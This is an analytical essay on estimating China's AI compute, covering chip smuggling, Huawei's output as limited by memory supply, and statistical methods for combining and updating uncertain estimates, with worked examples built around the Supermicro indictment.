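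The two diversion inputs, detection and accuracy, may also be correlated. If journalists and prosecutors pursue every rumour, they will find more of the smuggling but make more mistakes, so detection rises and accuracy falls, both of which lower the estimated total. If they publish only what they can prove, the opposite happens and the estimate rises. A correlation of −0.5 between the two inputs would widen the hand-worked range from 180,000–1.6 million H100e to about 160,000–1.8 million. This correlation matters much less than the one for sellers because accuracy varies so little.

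### Physical limits

Analysts use different evidence to estimate production inside China. Each chip needs certain parts, so a count of the scarcest part gives an upper limit on how many chips could be made.

Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. Grunewald and Fist estimated how many 910Cs Huawei could make from the number of dies it had. According to press and think-tank reports, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei. With two dies per chip and a 75% success rate in assembly, that is enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million 910Cs. The range comes directly from the low and high reported die counts.

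In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that memory had become scarcer than dies. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million memory stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and would run out of them around the end of 2025. For 2026 they expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The supply of dies alone would have allowed more than 5 million chips.

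The formula here is a minimum instead of a product:

chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

When an estimate multiplies several uncertain inputs, each one widens the range, but an estimate of how many chips can be built from a set of parts depends only on the scarcest part. If there is enough memory for only 300,000 chips, it makes no difference whether there are enough dies for 3 million or 6 million. An analyst who has identified the bottleneck can therefore ignore much of the uncertainty about the other parts.

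A physical limit is only as reliable as the count of the scarce part. The forecast by Patel and colleagues assumes that nobody smuggles memory into China. It also depends on how quickly CXMT can convert its production lines, because they estimate that China could make tens of millions of memory stacks with less than half of its memory-wafer capacity. The limit for 2026 is therefore partly a guess about how fast CXMT can learn. Later work still treats memory as the constraint. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its research, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

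### When two sources disagree

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS paper, also forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal imports of Nvidia's H200 to supply about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestic chips about 25%. He thought memory limited Huawei's output, but he had two incompatible figures for the supply, 2 million stacks (from Patel and colleagues) and 7 million. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 or 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. He gave the two figures equal weight.

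To give two sources equal weight, a simulation picks one at random in each run and draws a value from that source's distribution. Statisticians call this a mixture. About half the runs then have around 2 million stacks, half have around 7 million, and few have anything in between. Averaging the two sources would instead give 4.5 million stacks, a figure that neither source supports.

Suppose, for illustration, that each source could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, with 90% probability.

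| | Average of the two | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range (stacks) | 3.3–6.3 million | 1.5–9.6 million |
| Chance of 3.0–4.7 million | about 50% | about 5% |

The range for the average excludes the best estimates of both sources. Averaging makes sense when two people measure the same thing and make unrelated errors, which tend to cancel. Two sources that differ by a factor of 3.5 probably disagree about something basic, such as how quickly factories can change over, and then one of them is roughly right and the other is not. A blend keeps both possibilities open. (When Epoch AI combined its diversion and resale estimates, it averaged the draws, which narrowed the range.)

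The median of a blend can be a poor summary. In this example it is about 3.7 million stacks, which lies in the gap between the two sources' estimates, where the true value is least likely to be. It also depends heavily on the weights, so choosing equal weights is as much a judgment as choosing any others. Putting 60% of the weight on the lower source reduces the median to about 2.5 million, and putting 60% on the higher source raises it to about 5.5 million.

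### Where judgement decides

Both ends of the CNAS range for sales per seller come from press reports, but the centre of the resulting distribution is about 1,565 chips a year, nearly eight times the average in those reports. Grunewald and Fist put that average at about 200 chips per seller per year. They used it as the bottom of the range, at 17 chips a month, and took the top, 1,000 a month, from accounts of larger regular orders.

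The analysts chose this range because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and larger operations might have escaped notice. They acknowledged that press reports lean toward large orders. But the placement of the range affects the estimate more than anything else in the model. If the average seller had moved 200 chips, 75 sellers would have moved about 15,000, roughly a ninth of the published median.

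They could compare the result with another rough figure, drawn from three Chinese online marketplaces where they found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, or about 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and some listings may be fake. A seller's stock on one day is also not the same as a year's sales. The comparison therefore shows only that 140,000 is not absurd.

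The analysts had hardly any cases of cloud companies acting as fronts, so they reasoned about what smugglers could do without attracting attention. They counted about ten suitable companies in each of four countries and assumed that at most a quarter would take part, which gives an upper limit of ten companies. They capped the size of purchases at 100,000 chips a year because orders of around that size had already made the news. These are sensible guesses about how cautious smugglers would be, but there are no observations to test them against.

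A range should be wider when there is less evidence. Epoch AI kept the CNAS range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 but widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reports that year included a count of sellers. It also raised the ceiling on volume during the H20 ban after the Financial Times reported that one firm, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. The newspaper's figures imply a price of roughly $42,000 per chip, which puts the firm's sales at about 9,600 chips, or 38,000 a year. Because a single extreme case is useful for setting the top of a range but would be misleading as its centre, Epoch AI set the 99th percentile at 40,000.

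The resale estimate misses smuggled chips that never pass through a seller whom journalists could find. To correct for this, Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through intermediaries, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scales the estimate up accordingly. This adds about a fifth at 82% and three quarters at 57%. The main evidence for the high share is that every known diversion case involved an intermediary. But such cases are easier to discover because more people know about them, so the known cases may be a poor guide to the hidden ones.

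### What research on expert judgement recommends

Other fields that lack data, such as nuclear safety and conservation biology, have developed formal methods, called structured expert elicitation, for turning specialists' knowledge into probability distributions. These methods differ in detail, but most of their shared features are meant to counter people's tendency to set ranges too narrow.

One recommendation is to ask experts for the ends of a range before their best guess, because experts who give a best guess first tend to keep the ends close to it. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which ecologists often use, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally the probability that the true value lies between the ends. The CNAS appendix omits this probability for sales per seller. For the number of sellers, Grunewald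 and Fist used the opposite order, starting from a central figure and then setting the ends around it.

The IDEA protocol also asks several experts to answer privately, compare reasons, and then revise their answers privately, so that each can contribute what they know before the most confident person sways the rest. ChinaTalk did something similar when it published two estimates of China's total, one from supply and one from demand, which were made separately and compared only at the end. That comparison covered only the totals, but a panel could have compared estimates of each input.

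Epoch AI's estimates were less independent. It used the CNAS ranges in its resale model, and the people it thanks for feedback include Grunewald, Fist and Aqib Zakaria, who made the two estimates it compares with its own. Their comments may well have improved the report, but they also make it harder to treat the three studies as separate opinions about the uncertain inputs.

Every procedure includes recording the reasons for a choice, and the studies did better at this. Grunewald and Fist published their model online so that readers can change the inputs, and Epoch AI explains most of its ranges in footnotes. Grunewald weighted the two memory figures equally, which follows a standard method for combining expert judgments called a linear opinion pool.

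The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, adds a test of the experts. They also answer questions to which the organisers already know the answers, and experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim receive more weight. None of the smuggling studies describes such a test. The number of Hopper chips Nvidia had sold, which it disclosed as 4 million, would have been a good test question for anyone who had not yet heard the figure.

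Test questions about the detection rate are much harder to find, because nobody knows how many chips were smuggled in any year. Investigators could instead predict how many chips the next year's indictments will allege, and their ranges could be checked within months. A panel of prosecutors and customs officers might still do little to narrow the range for the detection rate itself, since all their experience would be with smugglers who were caught.

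## How are the sources of compute added into a national total?

Smuggled chips are one of four parts of China's usable compute. In April 2026, ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated each part separately and added up the estimates.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
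| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The separate demand-side estimate that ChinaTalk published also came to about 2.8 million.

### What each part rests on

The figure for legal imports is based on Nvidia's accounts but still involves some inference. Nvidia has not reported separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners estimates their volumes from Chinese customers' spending at Nvidia while those chips were legal. Epoch AI also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the controls of October 2022. ChinaTalk includes 32,500 of AMD's MI308X, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped that chip in volume. Leaving those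 chips out would lower the legal total by less than 5%.

For smuggled chips, Zakaria used the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024. For 2025 he ran his own simulation, which gave 312,000 H100e after he raised the estimate in response to the Supermicro indictment. He counted no smuggling before 2024, because until late 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as good as the restricted ones. By his estimates, China smuggled in about as much compute as it imported legally. ChinaTalk calls this strange, but explains that the legal purchases include many weak chips and that demand was low when the A100 first went on sale.

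Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller designers have together sold almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but these add up to only 204,000 H100e. Of the nine, Alibaba's chip company T-Head has sold the most, an estimated 470,000, and each counts as 0.15 H100e.

The outside analysts who supply the Huawei counts disagree about 2025. Patel and colleagues give the highest figure. The investment research firm Bernstein expected fewer of the stronger 910C than they did, and the US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000 chips. The last column of the table shows each count converted at the rates ChinaTalk uses.

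| Source | 910B in 2025 | 910C in 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 552,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 528,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 386,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 of both | | at most 154,000 |

With the Commerce Department's count, domestic compute would be about 530,000 H100e, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude the many that Huawei built from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Patel and colleagues consider the figure far too low. Counts for earlier years have also changed a lot. In July 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) used a reported 200,000 910Bs for 2024. Epoch AI, which published the article, now uses about 400,000.

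Disagreements about the smaller companies hardly affect the total. ChinaTalk puts Cambricon's sales at 170,000 chips. Epoch AI starts with the units sold in the annual report, uses revenue to estimate how many were cheap chips for small devices, and subtracts those to get about 135,000. The difference is about 9,000 H100e.

Of the four sources, remote access has the weakest evidence. Zakaria gave each known project a range, including the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor (the largest unknown), Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres elsewhere that appear in tender documents. Projects with confirmed chip counts got narrow ranges. He then multiplied the sum by an uncertain factor to allow for unreported deals, much as a smuggling estimate uses a detection rate. Most known deals are small compared with the total. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an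 American think tank, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips equal 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 such deals to reach the median.

### Adding the ends of the ranges

The published range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends.

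- Low ends: 395,000 + 193,500 + 560,000 + 600,000 = 1,748,500
- High ends: 570,000 + 1,345,000 + 1,100,000 + 1,800,000 = 4,815,000

The smuggling range was calculated the same way. Its low end is 17,500 for 2024 plus 176,000 for 2025, and its high end is 780,000 plus 565,000.

This would be right only if all four errors always went in the same direction. If they are independent, the chance that all four parts fall below their low ends is one in 160,000.

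A standard shortcut for independent errors is to take the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, square the distances, add them, and take the square root. In thousands of H100e:

- Downward: √(68² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609
- Upward: √(107² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203

Subtracting 609,000 from the central total and adding 1,203,000 to it gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e. The shortcut is exact only for normal distributions, and some of these ranges are lopsided, but treating smuggling and remote access as lognormal gives nearly the same answer. On this assumption, the published range would contain about 99% of the possible totals instead of 90%.

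The squares also show where the uncertainty comes from. Smuggling accounts for 55% of the upward total and remote access for 41%. Remote access accounts for about half of the downward total and domestic chips for a third, because the domestic range extends much further below its central estimate than above it. Legal imports contribute about 1% to each total, so a more accurate count of H20s would not noticeably improve the national figure.

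### Errors that go together

It is also unrealistic to assume that the errors in the estimates are completely independent. Zakaria had to judge how much smuggling and remote access reporters have missed. If he tends to overestimate unreported activity, both figures are too high. Both also depend on the mix of chips. Smugglers and foreign cloud companies both handled large numbers of B200s in 2025, so if B200s were a larger share of the supply than he assumed, both figures are too low. Shared errors like these widen the range for the total.

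Other links between the sources narrow the range of the total. A company with a large rented cluster in Malaysia has less reason to pay smugglers' prices, so if renting is higher than expected, smuggling may be lower. Some chips could also be counted twice. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips count as smuggled if they went to China, but as remote access if they are in a Southeast Asian data centre that Nvidia did not visit and Chinese customers rent them. An analyst who is unsure could easily include them in both parts, which would make the total too high.

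The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the links matter.

| How the errors are related | 90% range for the total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| All four rise and fall together | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Smuggling and remote access together, the others independent | 2.1–4.5 million |
| All four independent | 2.2–4.0 million |
| Smuggling and remote access partly offset (correlation −0.5) | 2.3–3.7 million |

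An analyst could avoid choosing a row by putting all four parts into one simulation and drawing the shared inputs, such as the proportion of B200s, once per run. Epoch AI did this on a smaller scale to combine smuggled compute in 2024 and 2025. Its yearly ranges add up to 253,000–1,708,000 H100e, and its range for the two years together is 294,000–1,593,000. The combined range is only modestly narrower, partly because most of the uncertainty comes from 2025.

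### Why the medians do not quite add

Adding the central estimates is also only approximately right when they are medians, which, unlike averages, do not always add exactly. Suppose two sources are each equally likely to supply 50, 100 or 200 units. Each has a median of 100, so the medians add up to 200. But five of the nine equally likely combinations come to more than 200, and the median of the sum is 250. It is higher because each source has a long upper tail, and a high value from either one is enough to make the total large.

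Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggled compute are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, which add up to 639,000, but its median for the two years together is 663,000. The effect on the national total is also small, because the domestic range is skewed downward, which partly offsets the long upper tails of smuggling and remote access. A simulated median would be about 2.9 million instead of 2.8 million. The central figures for legal imports and domestic chips are sums of best guesses for each chip model, not the output of one simulation. The 2.8 million is therefore best read as a sum of central estimates, though the error from calling it a median is tiny compared with the width of the range.

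### What the unit does to the total

The method of converting chips to H100e can change the total by more than the method of combining medians does. The H20 is the extreme case. If each of China's H20s counted as a full H100, which is arguably fair for serving models to users, China's total would be 4.1 million H100e instead of 2.8 million. A single figure can't measure both how large a model China could train and how many users it could serve.

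The smuggling estimate contains a simpler mistake with units. Zakaria treated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly have brought in H100s and H200s. Epoch AI's conversion, which accounts for the A100s, gives 103,000. For 2025, his 312,000 H100e correspond to 216,000 chips, or 1.4 H100e per chip, while Epoch AI assumes more B200s and B300s and gets 1.7. Converting his 2025 chips at Epoch AI's rate would add about 58,000 H100e, more than the 37,000 that the 2024 correction removes.

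Huawei's chips are harder to convert because nobody has published an 8-bit rating for the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit rating, and the chip's figure of 0.77 H100e depends on that assumption. Tech Buzz China's newsletter article *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* gives a similar rate at 16 bits, equating 16,000 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That works out to 0.7 to 0.8 of an H100 per 910C.

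These ratings are theoretical. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Counting each 910C as 0.6 H100e would reduce the total by 109,000 H100e. The 910C also lacks native support for FP8, the 8-bit number format in which DeepSeek trains its models. Tech Buzz China notes that DeepSeek works around this when running finished models by converting them to 8-bit integers. A company that wanted to train in FP8 would probably have to use 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C instead, at about 40% of an H100's 8-bit speed.

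| Change in counting | Effect on the total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips of 2024 include A100s | −37,000 |
| Smuggled chips of 2025 include more B200s and B300s | +58,000 |
| 910C at its tested speed | −109,000 |
| 910C at its 16-bit speed, for training in FP8 | −240,000 |
| H20 equal to an H100, for serving models | +1.27 million |

Apart from the H20, each of these is less than a tenth of the total. The corrections for Huawei matter more for an estimate of domestic chips alone, because the largest would remove over a quarter of the domestic portion.

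Rented chips may be less useful for a different reason. ChinaTalk suggests that communication delays between China and foreign data centres make rented compute unsuitable for large-scale training. A reader replied that delay should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because the chips in a training run communicate mostly within their own data centre, and engineers can start and monitor the run from another country. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

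### Failed chips and chips still on order

ChinaTalk's total, like most, does not subtract failed or retired chips. This has a small effect because most of China's compute is new. The A100s that Chinese companies bought between 2020 and 2022 are the most likely to be gone, and they account for only 62,000 H100e. Even if every A100, A800 and H800 in the legal count had stopped working, the total would fall by 217,000 H100e, or about 8%.

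Retirement is also hard to model, since it depends on demand as well as age. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, retired during 2023 about half of the chips it had owned at the end of 2022. For 2026, Epoch AI assumes no retirements, because customers still want the older chips. Chinese companies that cannot freely buy replacements have even more reason to keep old hardware running. Smuggled chips may be harder to keep running, because Nvidia does not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Any deduction for failures should probably be larger for smuggled chips than for the rest.

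The total also leaves out Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, which had been awaiting clearance. It counts a chip as soon as Nvidia or AMD records the sale, although according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, building and installing the servers can take weeks or months longer. Because the stock is growing so fast, a delay of a few months could easily matter more than failures do.

### How much does China rent?

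Remote access is the largest of the four parts and the one on which published estimates differ most. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated it at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The top of that range is five times the top of ChinaTalk's range.

The lower end of the range is the total compute that journalists have reported Chinese companies to be renting. For the upper end, King instead started with the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chip companies sold between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that the leading American AI laboratories use left about 11 million, and examining the owners whom Epoch AI groups as "Other" reduced this to 9 million.

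About 9 million is roughly all the AI compute in the world that a Chinese company could in principle rent. Chinese companies would be using that much only if the cloud companies had almost no other customers besides the American laboratories. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. The upper end still shows how little the sales records can rule out, because they record who bought a chip but not who uses it.

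A pair of limits like this can't simply replace a 90% range in the sum. With King's figures, China's total would run from 2.5 million to 10.8 million H100e, and a reader might wrongly take the middle of that range for the most likely value. ChinaTalk's lower end of 600,000 is also slightly below the amount King takes from the reports. The two figures are compatible if some of the reported clusters are smaller than journalists were told or are not yet running.

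The date of the estimate matters more for this part of the total than for any other. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity that American companies are building in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, on contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Whether to count reserved capacity before the chips are switched on is a matter of definition. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported in August that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were also expanding in the same three countries. Even an estimate that was right in April was therefore probably too low by the autumn.

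### China's share of the world total

ChinaTalk estimated that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's AI compute. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies own just over 5%. The two estimates use much of the same data and hardly disagree about the facts, but Epoch AI counts only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers obtained through official channels. Adding, one at a time, the sources it leaves out closes the gap, with 20 million H100e as the world total.

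| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| All legal imports and domestic chips | 1.4 million | 7% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| The same plus rented chips | 2.8 million | 14% |

The last figure is closer to a seventh than an eighth. The world total is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 15 April, nine days after announcing the 5% share, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e from its ownership data because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The smaller world total raises every share by about a twentieth of its value.

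Smuggled chips added to China's share should be subtracted from another owner's. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from smaller buyers, mostly in Asia, and that Nvidia's figures for its largest American customers are correct. The 14% that China can use cannot be compared directly with the more than 70% that Epoch AI says the five largest American companies own, because both figures include some of the chips China rents.

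Other published shares use different definitions. Tao cites Epoch AI for a Chinese share of roughly 15%, which matches China's share by location on Epoch AI's incomplete list of data centres. It is close to the 14% in the table but does not account for renting. King writes that the compute China is projected to own in 2026 is less than 5% of the United States' figure, whereas Epoch AI's 5% is a share of the world total.

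Smuggling's share of the total also depends on what the total includes. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of its total for China, which leaves out rented chips. Smuggled chips make up 16% of ChinaTalk's total. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure in ChinaTalk's total raises that share only to 22%, so most of the difference comes from what the two totals include.

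## How far does one new report move the median?

Aqib Zakaria's simulation of 2025 AI chip smuggling for ChinaTalk initially gave a median of 240,000 H100e. After the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, he raised the lower bound, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. He wrote that "every new data point can wildly alter the estimate."

The extra 72,000 H100e add 19% to ChinaTalk's figure for all smuggled chips and less than 3% to its national total. Almost none of this increase is sampling noise, because the median of such a simulation with 200,000 runs typically varies by only a few hundred H100e.

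### What Zakaria probably changed

The article doesn't list the inputs before and after the revision, but Zakaria more likely raised the bottom of the range for one or more inputs than threw out every total below some floor. The new 90% range runs from 176,000 to 565,000 H100e. The median is 1.8 times the low end, and the high end is 1.8 times the median, as in an ordinary lognormal distribution. Throwing out the low totals would have put the low end close to the floor and made the range lopsided.

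Raising one end of a lognormal range also raises the median, which is the geometric mean of the two ends. Suppose the top of Zakaria's range was 565,000 all along. The old median of 240,000 then implies a low end of about 102,000. Raising the low end to 176,000 gives a new median of √(176,000 × 565,000), or about 315,000, close to the published 312,000. The old range is a guess, but it shows how raising the lower bound alone could lift the median by almost a third.

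### The report as a floor

An analyst can also treat a new report as a strict floor and discard every simulated total below it. For example, a lognormal distribution with a median of 240,000 H100e and a 90% range of 120,000 to 480,000 has about a third of its totals below 200,000. A report that sets the floor at 200,000 would raise the median to about 288,000.

The Supermicro case alone can't support a floor that high. A company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers, but the US Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ties only about $510 million of them to specific shipments to China. An article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026), warns against confusing purchases with diversions.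 The table converts both amounts at Epoch AI's rate for the whole case, about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars.

| Floor (H100e) | What would justify it | New median (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | The $510 million of servers | 240,000 |
| 141,000 | All $2.5 billion of purchases | 254,000 |
| 200,000 | All the purchases and 59,000 H100e from other cases | 288,000 |
| 232,000 | All the purchases and 91,000 H100e from other cases | 312,000 |

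Even the second row overstates the effect, because some of the purchases date from 2024 and the estimate covers only 2025. Adding other cases requires checking that they involve different chips. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion of smuggled chips during the H20 ban, and Epoch AI converts that amount to about 44,000 H100e. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, along with some from Dell and Asus, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of them were also in the indictment.

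A floor also raises the median more when the analyst was less sure beforehand. With the same original median, a floor of 200,000 H100e would have raised the median to 380,000 if the original range had been 60,000 to 960,000, but only to 253,000 if it had been 170,000 to 340,000.

A floor also needs firm evidence behind it. The Department of Justice states that the charges are only accusations. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant has since pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder denies the charges. The plea makes it much more likely that a scheme existed, but it doesn't settle how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. An analyst who gives a floor of 200,000 an 80% chance of being right could apply it in 80% of the runs rather than all of them, which would lower the median from 288,000 to about 280,000.

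### The report as one more detected case

Epoch AI's diversion model treats a new case as a sample of a larger, mostly hidden total. In the hand calculation for that model, reporting is 80% accurate and a quarter of smuggling is discovered, so each alleged H100e that plausibly reached China adds 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2 H100e, to the estimate.

The Supermicro case contributes 106,000 H100e at its midpoint, which the model scales up to about 340,000 on the assumption that similar schemes have gone undiscovered. Without the case, the total would fall from about 610,000 to about 275,000, a much larger change than any plausible floor would produce.

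The method works only if the detection rate fits the search that produced the count. C4ADS searched trade records and found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI. At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by several cases in Epoch AI's table, that is about 540 chips. Dividing by a 25% detection rate would give a total of roughly 2,100. That is much too low compared with the other estimates, because a search of trade records finds a far smaller share than all the indictments and press investigations together.

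A fixed detection rate also pushes the estimate up as investigators find more of the chips already smuggled. Suppose the true total is 600,000 H100e and every report is accurate. When investigators have found 150,000, a 25% detection rate gives the correct total. When they have found 300,000, the same rate gives 1.2 million, even though no more chips have been smuggled, because the true detection rate has risen to 50% and the model still assumes 25%.

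### The report as evidence about the detection rate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Start with the old probability of each possible total. Multiply it by the probability of seeing the new report if that total were correct. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(total | report) = P(total) × P(report | total) ÷ P(report)

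A new report can lower the estimated total even when it reveals more smuggling, because it can also raise the estimated detection rate. Suppose an analyst knows of 150,000 smuggled H100e and considers detection rates of 10% and 60% equally likely. The total is then either 1.5 million or 250,000. A court then opens the files of a shipping company that worked for ten unrelated smugglers, four of whom had already been in the news. Four out of ten is about ten times as likely at a 60% detection rate as at 10%, so the lower total becomes more probable.

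If the detection rate were 10%, the probability that exactly four of the ten were already known would be about 1.1%. At 60%, it would be about 11.1%. The probability of the higher detection rate, and so of the 250,000 total, therefore rises from 50% to 91%. The probability-weighted average of the two totals falls from 875,000 to about 360,000. This ignores the six new smugglers' chips, but only a very large number of chips would reverse the result.

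Treating a report as evidence about the detection rate comes closest to Bayes' rule, because the analyst has to consider how probable the report would be under each total. Treating the report as a strict floor is a special case of the rule, correct when the report would be impossible below a certain total and equally probable at every total above it. If the analyst scales up at a fixed detection rate, the report cannot change the estimate of that rate.

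In a real case, the hard part is estimating P(report | total), and the Supermicro indictment offers mixed evidence about it. Prosecutors uncovered a very large scheme within about two years of its first purchases, which suggests big operations don't stay hidden for long. But they also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors, so inspections may catch less than one might hope.

### When is an exposed case news?

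If a model assumes that 25% of smuggling is detected, its estimate already includes the hidden three quarters. Discovering one of the hidden cases moves its chips from the hidden part of the estimate to the known part. The total should change only if the case was larger, or was easier or harder to detect, than the model predicted.

Suppose that in February 2026 an analyst had a median of 275,000 H100e, based on separate evidence such as counts of sellers, and assumed a detection rate of 25%. These were consistent, because the known cases other than Supermicro came to about 69,000 H100e after the discount for accuracy. The Supermicro indictment raises the known amount to about 154,000. If the detection rate is still 25%, the total is now 610,000, but if the total is still 275,000, the detection rate must be 56%.

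If each assumption could be wrong by the same factor, Bayes' rule gives the geometric mean of the two answers, which is a total of about 410,000 and a detection rate of about 37%. An analyst with strong separate evidence for the total would stay closer to 275,000, and one with a well-measured detection rate would move closer to 610,000.

Grunewald and Fist describe the CNAS figure for 2024 as covering both reported and unreported smuggling, and Zakaria kept it unchanged even though the Supermicro purchases began that year. He modelled 2025 in a similar way, so his estimate of 240,000 should also have allowed for some large undiscovered operations. The 30% rise suggests that it allowed for too few, or that he counted some smuggling twice.

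A period with no new smuggling cases should also change the estimate. Suppose a model implies a 60% chance that a very large case will come to light within a year. If such a case would raise the average estimate from 240,000 to 260,000, a year without one should lower it to 210,000, because the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current 240,000. If an analyst revises only when a case comes to light, the estimates will drift upward over time. None of the three smuggling studies reports lowering an estimate because an expected case failed to appear.

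Reports about a company that is already in the data need similar care. In late 2026 The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, which Reuters could not verify, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Megaspeed already accounts for up to 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's table, so adding the new figure on top could count some of them twice. (The match with Zakaria's earlier median is a coincidence, and his figure is in H100e.)

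### Which cases come to light, and when

Investigations take time, so the count for a recent year is less complete than for an older one. On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced an arrest over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI. By then the CNAS estimate for 2024 was more than a year old.

Suppose investigators find 20% of a year's smuggling within twelve months and 40% within three years. A count of 60,000 H100e after twelve months then implies a total of 300,000. An analyst who used the 40% rate from older years would get 150,000, and the estimate would double over the next two years as investigators found more cases. A reader could mistake that increase for growth in smuggling.

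The number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look. Grunewald and Fist recommend raising BIS's budget by 64% and paying whistleblowers. If these measures raised the detection rate from 25% to 40%, investigators would find 60% more smuggling even if the actual amount stayed the same, and a model with a fixed detection rate would wrongly estimate that smuggling had risen by 60%. If prosecutors turned to other crimes, the model would underestimate smuggling.

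Press coverage changes estimates of the volume per seller more than estimates of the number of sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, contacted 25 of them, and reported that many handled dozens of chips a month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another a single order of 2,000. An analyst who read only the first article would set a very different range for volume per seller than one who read only the second.

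Large deals are easier to hear about and make better stories. Suppose 90 sellers each move 100 chips a year and 10 sellers each move 2,000, so the average seller moves 290. If journalists are five times as likely to find a large seller as a small one, the sellers in their articles will average about 780. But the largest operations may be better at avoiding journalists, and there is no good way to tell which effect is stronger.

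Indictments tend to cover the episodes that prosecutors can document best. The $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks, just after Washington stopped sales of the H20. At that pace, a year's shipments would total almost $9 billion, more than three times what the company bought in two years. Figures like this are useful for setting the top of a range but are a poor guide to the average.

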